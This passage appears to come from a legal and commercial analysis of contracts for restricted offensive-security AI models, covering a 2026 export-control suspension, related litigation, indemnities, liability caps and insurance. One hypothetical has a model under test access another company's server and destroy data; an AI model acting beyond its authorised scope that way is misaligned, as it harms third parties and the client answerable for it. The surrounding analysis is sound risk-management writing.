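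Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this basis weak. The regulation concerns users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered every foreign national. More fundamentally, giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" only if somebody releases it. Fable's users send prompts and get answers but never see the model's code or weights (the learned numbers that make it work). The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

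The government's best counterargument is probably that someone can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training a rival on the answers. The essay responds that programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rules don't treat handing over the program as a deemed export.

Under another theory, a model's answer counts as technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. A testing firm might then need a licence to send foreign customers a report containing an exploit. The June letter didn't rely on this theory.

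Politicians questioned the process too. On 18 June, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) raised the order's consequences for American competitiveness. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, had testified that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

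No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a legal-software company that used Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June, alleging "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

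A provider that receives such a letter will comply with the order before contesting it. Any rights a client negotiates should therefore begin when the order takes effect, whether or not it is later found lawful.

### Who bears the loss

Legion sued the government and not Anthropic, possibly in part because of Anthropic's terms. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* summarises the May 2026 version, under which Anthropic can suspend access without liability and clients bear the resulting financial and data losses.

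| Event | What the provider owes the client | What the client may owe |
|---|---|---|
| Access stops during a test | Normally nothing | Refunds or damages to its customer; perhaps a minimum commitment to the provider |
| The model damages a system | Normally nothing | The owner's losses, and the provider's costs if the owner sues it too |
| An exploit leaks from the client | Nothing | Its customer's losses, and possibly the provider's |
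| An exploit leaks from the provider | Damages up to a cap, if the client proves a breach | Whatever it promised its customer |

OpenAI's only general warranty is that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. Daybreak's documentation says that approval doesn't remove every refusal or guarantee access to every model, so a blocked run probably doesn't breach that warranty.

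An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's costs when an outsider sues it. OpenAI indemnifies clients against claims that its services infringe intellectual property, and under Anthropic's terms each party makes a similar promise to the other. Neither indemnity would help a firm whose model deleted a hospital's database.

The client's promise to indemnify OpenAI is much broader. Suppose the example firm is testing a hospital's portal with GPT-5.6-Cyber, and the model gets into another company's server and destroys data worth $2 million. The owner sues both the firm and OpenAI. Because the access was unauthorised, the firm would probably have to pay OpenAI's damages and legal fees as well as its own. The addendum also removes the main contract's limits on the client's liability, so a firm that pays OpenAI $120,000 a year could owe it millions. Only government bodies that can't legally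 accept this indemnity are exempt.

The clause covers "any use" of the approved credentials that breaks the addendum. On a plain reading, that includes an attack by someone using a stolen login, so the firm's hardware keys protect its finances as well as its account.

The contract caps each side's liability, including OpenAI's, at what the client paid in the previous 12 months, except for indemnities, unpaid fees, and gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It also rules out claims for lost profits in most cases. One exception is a breach by OpenAI of its security commitments. If such a breach let exploits leak from OpenAI's systems, the firm could claim lost profits, but normally only up to its $120,000 in fees.

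### Whether restricted models count as beta

The liability cap can be much lower if the model counts as a beta service, which Anthropic defines as one in "pre-release, beta, preview or similar trial form". Anthropic gives no indemnity for beta services and caps its liability at $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower. For the example firm, the cap is $1,000, less than the $1,200 it spends on tokens for one engagement.

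Mythos Preview probably counted as beta, since the word "preview" was in its name. Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't, because Anthropic sells it at a published price through its verification programmes and doesn't label it beta. But the phrase "similar trial form" is vague enough to dispute, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system for client-held records, is in beta. If that system leaked a customer's security flaws, Anthropic could argue for the $1,000 cap even though the model is a finished product.

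OpenAI is stricter. Its services agreement excludes all liability for beta services, which OpenAI defines to include anything it offers on an "early access" basis. The version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in its API has "preview" in its name. GPT-6 Cyber is harder to classify, because OpenAI released it in stages to clients it had approved separately. A client should ask for written confirmation that the model it is buying isn't a beta service.

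### A 30-day stop at the example firm

With 60 engagements a year, a 30-day stop affects about five. The possible loss depends on what customers pay for a whole engagement, including the testers' own work. At $120 an hour and 1,800 hours a year, 40 testers cost $8.64 million, or $144,000 per engagement, so we assume a price of $150,000. The part that depends on the model averages only $5,100 under the contract suggested earlier, with its base fee raised to cover checking.

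| What the five customers do | Lost income | Token costs saved | Compensation for a suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accept a manual test without the model fees | $25,500 | $6,000 | $0 |
| One cancels and four accept a manual test | $170,400 | $6,000 | $0 |
| All cancel | $750,000 | $6,000 | $0 |

The firm saves only what it would have paid for the runs it didn't make. OpenAI's terms also give it nothing for an ordinary suspension. Even if the firm proved a breach and overcame the exclusion of lost profits, the $120,000 cap wouldn't cover one cancelled engagement.

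A minimum spending commitment could increase the firm's losses. Suppose the firm had promised OpenAI $120,000 for the year and had paid $50,000 when OpenAI ended the whole agreement. The remaining $70,000 would be due immediately. If the firm lost only its Daybreak access, it could still spend the money on ordinary models, but those refuse much of its work. The firm should avoid a commitment on a restricted model unless the commitment ends when the access does.

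### What insurance might cover

Insurers have published little about restricted models, so the firm can only compare ordinary policies with these risks and then ask its own insurer. A customer's claim that a test damaged its systems would most naturally fall under professional liability cover. However, such policies often exclude liability that a business accepted only by contract, so they might not cover the unlimited indemnity to OpenAI.

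Some cyber insurance policies pay for income lost when a supplier's systems fail. A deliberate suspension may not qualify as a failure, and many policies exclude losses from government orders. The June shutdown was a deliberate suspension under a government order, so claiming for losses from it would have been difficult.

The firm should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy would cover an incident in which a model the firm is allowed to use attacks an off-limits server. If not, $150,000 may be too low a price for the engagement.

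### What a client can ask for

Five business days' notice of a suspension would let the firm reschedule tests. A provider that suspects a stolen login has good reason to refuse, because a thief would use those days to do as much as possible. Anthropic also could not have given five days' notice in June, when the government order took effect immediately. A client can reasonably ask for advance notice of programme changes and for an explanation within one business day of an emergency suspension.

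**Finishing work in progress.** A sudden stop can leave test accounts or half-installed tools on a customer's server. Three more days of access would help the firm clean up, but the test in progress may be what worried the provider. Cleaning up by hand is safer, and testers can do it if they have the run logs. The firm should keep its own copy of the logs and ask for continued access to any records the provider holds.

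**Prepaid fees.** After a government order or a mistaken suspension, a provider shouldn't keep prepaid fees on the grounds that refunds reward clients who break the rules or that it had reserved capacity for the client. OpenAI already refunds unused prepaid amounts if it ends an agreement because of an intellectual-property claim. The firm shouldn't give up much to get a refund term, though, since a month of tokens costs it only $6,000.

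A contract can name a substitute model for the client to use if an order suspends the main one. The June order covered two of Anthropic's models but not the others. Under a similar order now, a client with Red Team Access could move from Mythos 5.2 to Opus 5.5 and keep its tier's filters. On CyScenarioBench, the cybersecurity test mentioned earlier, Anthropic reports 67.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, so the client might find fewer flaws but could keep working. A provider will hesitate to guarantee a substitute, because the next order could cover that model too and because it doesn't want to keep an old model running for one client.

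A firm needs advance approval from a second provider in case its first provider suspends it, since a substitute model from the same provider wouldn't help and a new application can take weeks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies in June to record when access stopped and which model they used instead. A testing firm could need that record to explain why a test missed something.

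A client could also prepare for another order based on nationality by keeping a verified list of users who are US citizens or permanent residents. The provider might then be able to leave those users connected. Employment law may limit how the client uses such a list, and a client in Germany would gain little from it.

**Human review** of suspensions is probably the most valuable request for a client that has done nothing wrong. If a reviewer lifts a mistaken suspension after three days instead of 30, it affects an average of half an engagement instead of five. Review takes up the provider's staff time, and a detailed explanation could teach attackers how its monitoring works. But the client only needs to know which requests caused the problem, so that it can produce the signed authorisation for them. A reviewer at the provider can't overrule a government order, however.

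A clause that respects most of these objections might read:

> Within one business day of a suspension, the provider will tell the client the category of concern and which requests were involved, unless the law forbids it. If the client asks, a person who took no part in the decision to suspend will review it within two more business days. Unless the client broke the terms, the provider will refund unused prepaid fees and offer access to the substitute model named in this contract, if the law allows.

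A firm that applies through a portal probably won't get this. It has more control over what it promises its own customers:

> If the firm loses access to a model through no fault of its own, it may use another method or postpone the test by up to 30 days, and will tell the customer which parts of the test this affects. If neither option meets the customer's needs, the customer may cancel and pay only for work already delivered.

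A hospital with a fixed launch date may reject the 30-day delay. The firm could then promise a manual test by the original date, at a price that excludes the model fees. The firm would lose about $5,100, compared with $150,000 if the hospital cancelled.
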